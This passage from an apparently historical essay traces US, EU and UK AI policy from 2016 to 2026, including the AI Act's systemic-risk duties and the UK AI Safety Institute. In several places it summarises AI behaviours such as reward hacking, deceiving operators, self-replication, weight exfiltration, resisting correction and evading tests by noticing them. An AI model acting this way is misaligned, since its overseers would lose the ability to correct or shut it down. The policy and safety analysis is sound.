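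The best evidence in the report for this premise was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that summer. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, which might switch off its cameras if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if that lets it finish faster. These are everyday versions of the badly stated goals Wiener warned about, and engineers who learn to prevent them in a cleaning robot learn something about preventing them in a much more capable machine.

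Studying other present risks teaches less about superintelligent machines. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and write special tests for each. This would have helped with a failure the report described, in which a program that scored well on photographs in general captioned photographs of dark-skinned people "gorilla". That program had no reason to behave differently during a test, but if Bostrom was right about intermediate aims, a capable machine with the wrong goal might have one, because its developers would correct it if they saw the goal. Critch had warned the White House to expect machines that found clever ways around their constraints, and research on privacy does not prepare anyone for them.

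### What the two documents recommended

The National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations in the main report, and several would have been useful even if the verdict was wrong. The council asked the subcommittee to watch for milestones, keep the list up to date and report regularly to senior officials. It also asked the government to follow progress in other countries, and companies to tell the government if they expected to reach a milestone soon. It noted that this monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories more secretive. The council recommended long-term basic research, which companies were unlikely to fund, and asked AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of "AI safety engineering", but offered no money for that work.

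The research plan went further. One of its seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure, and it included a paragraph on systems that might eventually rewrite their own software, which the plan called "recursive self-improvement". The National Science and Technology Council asked for research on four subjects:

- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended;
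- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value;
- values that the system provably cannot alter when it modifies itself.

NASA's team had raised the last problem in 1980. Officials now listed it as a subject for federal research, though nothing suggests they had read the NASA study. The plan did not specify how much of the government's AI budget, about $1.1 billion in 2015 for unclassified research, should go to any of this research.

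### What Obama told Wired

Obama discussed the subject, including Bostrom's book, with *Wired* that month. In remarks that MIRI quoted, he said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he thought there was some prudence in choosing benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

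His answer was close to the report's, but he was clearer that it depended on people noticing general AI early enough to solve the problem of controlling it. Bostrom had argued that the safety research might take longer than building the machine, in which case a government that waited for the benchmarks would start too late.

### The Pentagon's advisers

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, mostly on defence, delivered a separate study to the Pentagon. The study's sponsors had written that the Defense Department needed a science of general machine intelligence to build robust and versatile machines. The report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), advised that spending on AGI "should be modest".

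The group was blunter than the White House about claims of existential danger, such as Stephen Hawking's that full AI could end the human race and Elon Musk's that AI was "our biggest existential threat". It wrote that such claims "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and gave several reasons.

The fears concerned AGI, a small research area whose fame exceeded its results. The recent revolution was in deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, and JASON expected it to affect AGI "only modestly". Computers' past victories at games had also misled people. A 1997 *New York Times* article had predicted that a computer able to beat a Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. The computer that did so in 2016 used deep learning and massive search, with no breakthrough in general reasoning. Military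 robots were not evidence of progress toward AGI either. A drone that follows complicated rules is autonomous in the sense that a thermostat is automatic, but the public imagined that autonomous machines had wills of their own. None of the Pentagon's plans for AI depended on AGI.

JASON was right about drones, and right that winning at Go did not amount to general intelligence. But if machines without general intelligence keep mastering tasks that seem to need it, they may master dangerous tasks too. JASON also relied on a panel of AI researchers, convened by Stanford University, that looked only as far as 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an *imminent* threat. That finding did not make people who worried about a more distant threat uninformed. JASON cited an open letter of 2015 as an example of public alarm, but the White House's research plan had quoted approvingly from the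 research priorities that accompanied that letter.

JASON's largest mistake was its forecast about deep learning, and one of its own examples gave a reason to doubt that forecast. A computer could pick out the people in a street photograph and recognise that one was playing an accordion. It could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's bag. JASON wrote that a large enough collection of data on human actions might change that. Models later trained on very large collections of text and pictures can answer questions of this kind.

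The same study gave a serious reason for concern about control, because JASON found deep learning weak on the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and accountability. A trained network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and it fails in ways that engineers can neither foresee nor easily explain. JASON therefore wanted the Pentagon to support a real engineering discipline for AI, much as the White House had asked for safety engineering. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) drew public attention to the study that month, emphasizing the advances in neural networks. In its February newsletter, MIRI (2017) contrasted JASON's verdict with the World Economic Forum's risk report for that year. The forum had thought it might be "prudent – or even morally obligatory" to consider how to avoid the threat from an AGI that learned to improve itself.

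### Critics and defenders

Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2002 book for democratic control of superintelligent machines, thought the White House had badly underestimated AI. The report had observed that people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) instead compared it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so technology would eventually produce better ones. Human brains are all roughly alike, but he expected artificial ones to differ in size as much as buildings do. He argued that rich people could buy the largest, use them to become richer, and leave everyone else unable to follow the most important decisions.

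Hibbard gave no date, so his argument does not refute the forecast of at least two decades, and he only suspected that officials had understated the matter to avoid alarming the public. He proposed that the public have a right to know the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and that the government search for powerful AI as it searches for nuclear and biological weapons. The White House had recommended transparency only for certain uses, such as systems that states buy with federal grants to make decisions about individuals. Hibbard's proposal is more damaging to the report than his other criticisms because someone who took superintelligence seriously would want such a policy at once, and the committee did not think it necessary.

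Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought the report had been wise to set the Singularity aside. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, called the best AI programs idiot savants and saw no sign that progress towards general AI would pick up. He thought the report should have dealt with two nearer problems, the personal data that companies collect and the chance that AI would destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared. He also wanted the public to understand that a program that plays Go superbly cannot drive a car.

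The best defence of the verdict, which holds even if the forecast was wrong, is that nobody in 2016 could have written a good law about superintelligence, because nobody knew what kind of system might lead to it. A law passed then might have targeted the wrong technology, as the 2003 clause had. Research was useful however AI developed. MIRI, which had as much reason as anyone to object, called the recommendations on AGI reasonable and the whole report "very promising".

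That defence justifies the absence of regulation better than it justifies the statement that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. Even without knowing what kind of machine was coming, the government could have spent much more on the four research subjects in its own plan, or paid a permanent staff to watch for the milestones.

### What survived

The Obama administration had three months left in office when it published its October 2016 report on AI. In December it carried out one of that report's recommendations by publishing *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which proposed training and help for workers displaced by machines. As in the 1960s, the government studied fears about job losses separately and in detail.

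Of the 2016 reports, the research plan lasted longest. The Trump administration asked for comments on it in 2018, and AAAI (2018) called it a significant document and responded to each of its strategies. After President Trump signed an order in February 2019 to promote American leadership in AI, officials issued an updated version, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from NITRD, the federal programme for computing research whose officials had written the original. Congress then passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which requires a committee of federal agencies to keep a strategic plan for AI research and update it at least every three years.

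The recommendations on milestones had less success. No updated public list seems to have followed, and the arrangement relied on a subcommittee that a new administration had no duty to keep. Companies did not have to tell the government what they expected to build until the 2023 order. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models resembles the 2016 request that industry keep officials informed, but there is no evidence that its drafters had that request in mind.

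## The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017

On 31 May 2016, a week after the White House's first AI workshop, Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented a draft report on robots and the law. She warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and that people might then be unable to control it. On 16 February 2017 Parliament adopted a revised text that kept the statement that AI might surpass human intellect but dropped the warning about control. European law did address loss of control seven years later, though mostly for reasons other than Delvaux's report.

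### How the committee softened the warning

Delvaux wrote for the Committee on Legal Affairs, which had set up a working group in January 2015 to draft civil-law rules for robots. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) deals mostly with cars, drones, care robots, personal data and who should pay for damage. In a recital, one of the opening statements that give the reasons for a text, Delvaux warned that if people did not prepare, AI could pose "a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps to its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". She did not return to the subject in the explanatory statement at the end of the draft.

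Members of the committee proposed five changes to this recital, which the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) records side by side:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete it.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the forecast of "a few decades" and cut everything about control and survival.
- Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted people to monitor AI closely, where Delvaux had asked them to prepare for it.
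- Notis Marias, a Greek member, added that AI might surpass people "to some degree".
- Delvaux replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective" and kept the rest.

The committee combined Delvaux's vaguer date with Voss's cut. The new wording already appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee finished on 27 January, so the full Parliament did not soften the sentence further. The final version, in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), differs from the draft as follows.

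| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Danger to human control | Possible, if people do not prepare | Removed |
| Danger to human survival | Possible, as a consequence | Removed |
| Asimov's Laws | Addressed to designers, makers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Addressed to the same people, with no mention of self-awareness |
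| Robots more autonomous than anyone can now predict | The Commission should propose new law when they become possible | Removed |
| Research on risk | Programmes with quick checks on their results, to find the real risks and opportunities | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", with no mention of quick checks |
| Keeping control | No general demand | Essential that humans control intelligent machines "at all times" |

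Parliament deleted the passage explaining why people might lose control of intelligent machines, but it made its demands stricter by asking for permanent human control. It did not say how anyone could provide that guarantee, which NASA's team had thought nearly impossible in 1980.

Removing the promise to update the law probably mattered more than changing the recital. The promise would have given the Commission a reason to look again when the technology advanced faster than forecast. The White House's 2016 verdict gave no reason to look again either.

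Members removed both the warning of danger and Delvaux's prediction of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, which she had herself proposed to delete. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017) records the debate on 15 February in the original languages. In it, Kallas gave a reason for distrusting such forecasts. Books and films were good for starting emotional discussions, she said, but anyone who thought of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* would "get it wrong". Delvaux did not defend the deleted passage, but spoke about liability, data, ethics and jobs, and asked for a serious debate on a universal income.

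The main dispute was over jobs. Delvaux's draft had asked governments to seriously consider a general basic income, but the majority removed this request. After the vote, she said she was disappointed that liberals, conservatives and the centre-right had refused to consider the possible harm to employment, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

### What Parliament could ask for

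Normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, which Parliament and the national governments then amend and vote on. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members of Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission can refuse, but must give its reasons. Delvaux's text was such a request, so it created no duties for companies and no rights for people injured by robots.

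The resolution needed 376 votes, a majority of Parliament's 751 seats, and passed by either published count. The official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the result as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, while EU Reporter gave 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

Members asked the Commission for a law on the questions of robotics and AI that they could foresee over the next 10 to 15 years. They also wanted:

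- **An agency.** Delvaux had called for a European agency for robotics and AI, with engineers, ethicists and regulators on its staff. Parliament asked the Commission only to consider one.
- **A register.** Officials would register advanced robots, but in the adopted text only "where relevant and necessary" for particular categories.
- **A code of conduct.** Engineers would follow it voluntarily. In the draft, an accompanying model licence told designers to fit "kill switches" consistent with "reasonable design objectives", and asked them to make a robot's actions reversible where possible.
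- **New rules on liability.** Delvaux wanted strict liability, under which an injured person has to prove the damage and its cause but not that anyone was careless. Parliament left the Commission to choose between that and a system that puts the burden on whoever is best able to reduce the risk.

The request for a kill switch came closest to addressing the warning. But the code let designers decide that an effective switch was inconsistent with a machine's purpose, and it did not cover machines that resisted being switched off. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called the code the most important recommendation and regretted that most news reports had ignored it in favour of headlines about "personhood" for robots.

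### Electronic persons

A legal person is anything, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, owe money and go to court. Delvaux asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots could have a similar status as "electronic persons".

If a delivery robot that learns from experience knocked down a pedestrian, its maker might argue that the robot left the factory in good order and picked up the dangerous habit later, and its owner might argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Under the options that Parliament listed, the robot's maker, programmer, owner or user would already have paid into a fund linked to the robot's registration number. The pedestrian could claim from the fund without settling which of them was at fault.

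Most of the compensation in this scheme would come from the fund, which could exist without making the robot a legal person. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would also compensate the pedestrian. Electronic personality would matter mainly if it reduced what the people behind the robot had to pay. Delvaux's draft would have moved in that direction by limiting contributors' liability and capping claims for property damage at the size of the fund. She also proposed that the more a robot could learn, the less responsibility other parties should bear.

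Parliament narrowed Delvaux's proposals. It dropped the "specific rights" she had suggested for electronic persons, leaving a duty to make good any damage, and deferred the idea to "the long run". For the present, it wrote, responsibility must lie with a human. It kept limited liability as an option to study. Even so, Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction" in the debate.

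In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing legal personality for robots. The organiser, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, explained in SIDO Lyon's *AI and Robotics* that the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy and might include it. Euronews (2018) reported that the signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

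1. Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, under the influence of science fiction and sensational press announcements. It was wrong to assume that nobody could hold a human being liable for a self-learning machine.
2. None of the existing kinds of legal person fitted. A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as dignity and pay. A company has people behind it who direct it, and a trust has a trustee, so either model would lead back to a human being.
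3. The status would let manufacturers escape responsibility, a point that MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) also reported.

The third point is the strongest because it holds however capable the machines become. The second is weaker against the adopted text than against the draft, since Parliament had already removed the rights, and a legislature could in principle create a status that carried only a duty to pay. The first depended on the technology of 2018. AI systems have since become much more autonomous, but the signatories were right that a law can still make the manufacturer pay.

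Delvaux answered that she had wanted to start a discussion about liability and had not meant that electronic personality was the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019).

### How the Commission replied

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave the first reply in the February 2017 debate. He said that existing laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already covered robots. The Commission was reviewing its 1985 directive on defective products and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. He said Parliament's other ideas would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis". He did not mention the agency, electronic persons or AI that surpassed human intellect, but he said there were creative and social activities "where robots cannot and will never replace us". The Commission later sent a formal written response,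 which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310.

The Commission published the strategy the signatories had been waiting for, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, 13 days after their letter. It offered research funding, ethics guidelines and guidance on liability, but no agency and no electronic personality. Before the letter went out, Brussels insiders had told Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, that the draft report was far-fetched and the Commission was not eager for an agency. The letter probably helped to end an idea that the Commission had never liked.

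In 2019 an expert group that advised the Commission on liability found it unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons could be held liable for any harm. Parliament itself took the same view in October 2020, in a resolution on liability for AI written by Voss, who had cut the control passage in 2016.

### From uses to models

In April 2020 a draft opinion for Parliament's culture committee repeated the softened sentence that "in the long-term" AI might surpass human intellectual capacity, and concluded that people must be able to control and check AI's decisions (Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2015(INI)*). That October, Parliament adopted a much fuller request for a law on the ethics of AI, based on a report by Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist.

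The Commission cited that second request when it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use and contained no rule about superhuman AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. Someone had to be able to oversee a high-risk system and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Most other uses would remain unrestricted.

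This approach suits a program that only sorts job applications, but not a model that can also write software and explain chemistry, because its maker has not given it one purpose that a regulator could classify. National governments had noticed the problem by late 2021 and began to draft provisions on general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the governments agreed a common position that contained a section on general-purpose systems but left most of the details to the Commission.

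After ChatGPT's release, this technical problem became the main dispute over the Act. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual address to Parliament. In November France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. On 9 December 2023 negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024.

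### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines such risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming health, safety, public security or fundamental rights on a large scale.

The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A chip that did 10^15 useful operations a second would need over 300 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is not among the most capable despite the computation used to train it. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities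 and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

Developers of these models must do four things under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of these articles mentions superintelligence or loss of control. However, recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital cannot impose a duty by itself, but regulators and courts use it to interpret the articles. A developer that ignored loss of control would therefore struggle to argue that it had assessed its systemic risks as Article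 55 requires.

The Act defines the class by comparing a model with the most advanced models of the day, not with people, so a model that surpassed every human would be subject to the same four duties as one that was merely the best on the market. The Act also exempts military uses, and research and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the Act did not cover a powerful model it used only for its own research, although Bostrom's argument gives reasons to worry about such a machine before anyone sells it.

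### The Code of Practice of 2025

The four duties are broad, so the Act provided for a code of practice to explain how developers could meet them. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, was one of the chairs for the part on safety. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks in each model of this class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The experts defined loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They listed possible sources, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The chapter comes much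 closer than Delvaux did to the problem NASA's team had described, because it covers a machine that resists correction.

A signatory must set out in advance the levels of risk it would accept, test the model against them, and explain its conclusions to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. If the risk is too high, it must take further measures, which may include withholding the model. It must report a serious security breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

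These commitments have two weaknesses. The companies set the levels of acceptable risk themselves, subject to the AI Office's review, and tests for deception may fail on a model that can tell when it is being tested. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

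The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone most of the requirements for high-risk uses, including the stop button, to December 2027. The Commission did not propose to weaken Article 55 or remove the 10^25 presumption.

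### What came from the resolution and what came from ChatGPT

The 2017 resolution had little influence on the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Parliament had deleted the concern they address, and the 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain it. Recital 110's phrase about control and alignment is identical to one in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in Britain five weeks before the deal on the Act, which suggests that the declaration was a source. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 explain why negotiators were willing to include the phrase.

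The resolution more plausibly influenced the parts of the Act that concern uses. Parliament had asked for human control, a register and a code of conduct, and the 2021 proposal included human oversight, a public database of high-risk systems and voluntary codes. Parliament built on its 2017 request in October 2020, and the Commission said it had taken the later request into account. Other bodies had also asked for human oversight in the meantime, including the Commission's own expert group on AI ethics in 2019, so the resolution was one influence among several. The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, resembles the agency that Delvaux wanted, but its main task is to supervise general-purpose models, which her draft did not discuss.

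Progress was slower on liability, her main subject. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. But the EU adopted a new directive on defective products in 2024 that treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to go on learning after its sale, so the maker of the delivery robot could no longer escape liability just by showing that the robot was in good order when it left the factory. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

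## The United Kingdom, from a 2016 inquiry to the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government founded an institute to test the most advanced AI systems and told it to look for signs that people might lose control of them. Fifty years earlier, the main public funder of British university science had commissioned a report that dismissed the prospect of a general-purpose thinking machine. Official views changed slowly until 2023, then shifted within a few months.

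### Lighthill and the year 2000

Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, wanted help deciding which AI projects to fund, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* by the Stanford computer scientist McCarthy. Flowers turned to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was new to the field. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) gave a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and talking to researchers, including I. J. Good.

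Lighthill's main objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves problems by trying out possibilities soon has too many to try. With 30 possible moves at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and about 590 trillion of ten. Lighthill found that programs avoided this only when people supplied extensive knowledge about one narrow subject, which made a general-purpose machine seem a distant prospect. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such forecasts with earlier ones, which had failed.

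He was right about 2000. But his argument applied to programs whose knowledge people had to enter by hand, and he thought a machine could learn to recognise speech only with a tiny vocabulary. Systems that learn from enormous datasets later overcame that obstacle. In the meantime, his report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

### The committee that asked for a commission

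In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which scrutinises the government's science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It had asked ministers for a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy, and they had been unable to produce one.

The Science and Technology Committee took evidence on 24 May, the day of the White House's first AI workshop. One member raised the film *Terminator*, and another asked whether engineers could build Asimov's laws into robots. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, drew the discussion back from "the apocalyptic abyss" and thanked the first panel. She then asked Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, how close general-purpose machines were. He said that in surveys the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance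 of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it.

Cotton-Barratt told the members that it was too early to settle the long-term questions in law. He advised them to write rules for present systems that would still work if the systems became radically more capable. Blackwood asked whether it was also too early for research on how to check that a learning machine would do what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt said it would be for most technologies, because research gets easier as the technology gets closer, but he made an exception for AI because it might transform society so completely. This was a better reason for starting early than any forecast, since it held even if the machine was decades away. It did assume that researchers could learn something useful before the machine existed.

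Little of this reached the committee's conclusions. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) noted that general AI did not exist and that people disagreed about whether it was possible. It quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". The rest of the report covered jobs, bias, privacy, liability and the difficulty of verifying systems that keep learning after release. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said at its launch that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars* (Science and Technology Committee, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016).

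The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field, as did the White House in a report published the same day, 12 October. But the committee also asked for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to set out principles and advise ministers on any regulation of AI needed to put "limits to its progression". The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied organisations had suggested something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s, which led to a law and a regulator for embryo research. A permanent commission could have revisited the question of superintelligence as the technology changed.

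Ministers did not want a standing commission. In December 2016 an MP or peer asked them how far the White House's recommendations applied to Britain, and they replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were studying machine learning and the governance of data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). A letter from the prime minister, Theresa May, mentioned the committee's report in connection with strategy and skills (10 Downing Street, 2016). The government formally replied to the report on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the reply's indication that ministers would draw on expertise to find "the soundest regulation". The government did not set up a standing commission. In 2018 it created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on the uses of existing systems.

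### The sentence of 2021

The next official mentions of superhuman AI were dismissive or theatrical. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes a House of Lords committee that discussed superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee also suggested that Britain hold a global summit on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. In September 2019 the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but proposed no policy on the matter.

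Johnson's government went further in its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021. Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals differ from what people want. They had thus accepted that a government should prepare for the problem Bostrom described. They promised that the Office for Artificial Intelligence would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, and that the government would monitor AI progress more precisely. They did not attach a budget to the promise or propose any law.

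People in the effective altruism movement, which encourages its members to work where they can do the most good and gives much attention to human extinction, credit the sentence to a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Three months before the strategy, the centre published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on extreme risks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, and Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord also urged Parliament to put eight units in government departments in charge of extreme risks, including AI safety. The dates and connections make the claim plausible, but it comes from people who share the centre's aims and who did not describe how the sentence was drafted.

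The sentence had little immediate effect. In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". It wanted them to regulate the use of AI, not the technology itself.

### What changed in 2023

On 29 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI regulation that kept to this approach. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, and proposed no new law at first. It briefly mentioned existential risk from AGI as a high-impact, low-probability risk.

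The government's position then changed quickly.

- **24 April.** Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. At this stage it was meant to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities as well as to make AI safe.
- **24 May.** Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later all three men signed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction.
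- **7 June.** Sunak announced in Washington that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety.
- **12 June.** He told a London technology conference that the same three companies would give the taskforce early or priority access to their models for research.
- **18 June.** The government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. He had written in April that companies were racing to build "God-like AI". In an earlier essay, which the AI Now Institute quoted, he had asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind.

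The taskforce's chair reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* had recommended a direct line to the prime minister. In September the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and safety became its main focus.

Sunak still refused to legislate. On 31 August the Commons science committee asked for a narrow AI bill so that Britain would not fall behind the European Union. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people called superintelligence. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that he would not rush to write laws for something the government did not fully understand.

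Sunak changed his view largely because of ChatGPT and the company heads' warnings. Britain's position explains why he chose a summit and a testing body. As Ritchie and his co-authors point out, Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. But it had DeepMind, two university centres that studied existential risk, and a government willing to pay for testing.

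### Bletchley Park

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration.

The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. The declaration attributes the danger partly to misuse and partly to problems of control and alignment, which EU negotiators later included in recital 110 of the AI Act. It says these problems arise in part because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They promised to identify shared risks, build policies suited to each country and meet again.

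The declaration matters because the United States and China both signed it, accepting in writing that loss of control is a risk governments should deal with together. In 2016 the British and American governments had treated loss of control as a subject for research, and in 2017 the European Parliament had deleted it from a resolution. The declaration does not mention superintelligence, limit any system or bind anyone.

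On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. The companies did not accept a legal duty to submit their models for testing.

### The institute's tests and their limits

Sunak's government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Donelan opened its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by quoting Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The officials listed four subjects for testing:

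- abilities that would help criminals or hostile states, for example in cyberattacks or chemistry;
- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people who try to break them;
- loss of control.

Under the last heading, evaluators would look for a model's ability to deceive human operators, copy itself without help and adapt when people tried to intervene. To test for copying, for example, they might give a model a budget and a cloud computing account and see whether it could rent a machine and set up a working copy of itself there. The officials also thought the institute might track how far people could use AI to build more powerful AI, the first step in Good's intelligence explosion.

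The department acknowledged that evaluators might underestimate a system's abilities or fail to find their limits. The institute would therefore never declare a system safe. It was "not a regulator" and had no say over whether a company released a model. But the department had a good argument for founding it, because most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The department also said that only governments could test for some threats to national security, because the work needs secret knowledge.

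The government promised to keep the taskforce's funding at its 2024–25 level every year until 2030, as long as the institute still needed it. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure, which implies about $80 million for the institute. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

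The institute's access to models was less certain than its funding. In the spring of 2024 journalists reported that most of the companies had not let it test unreleased models. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though companies could still decide what to show and when.

### The critics and the replies

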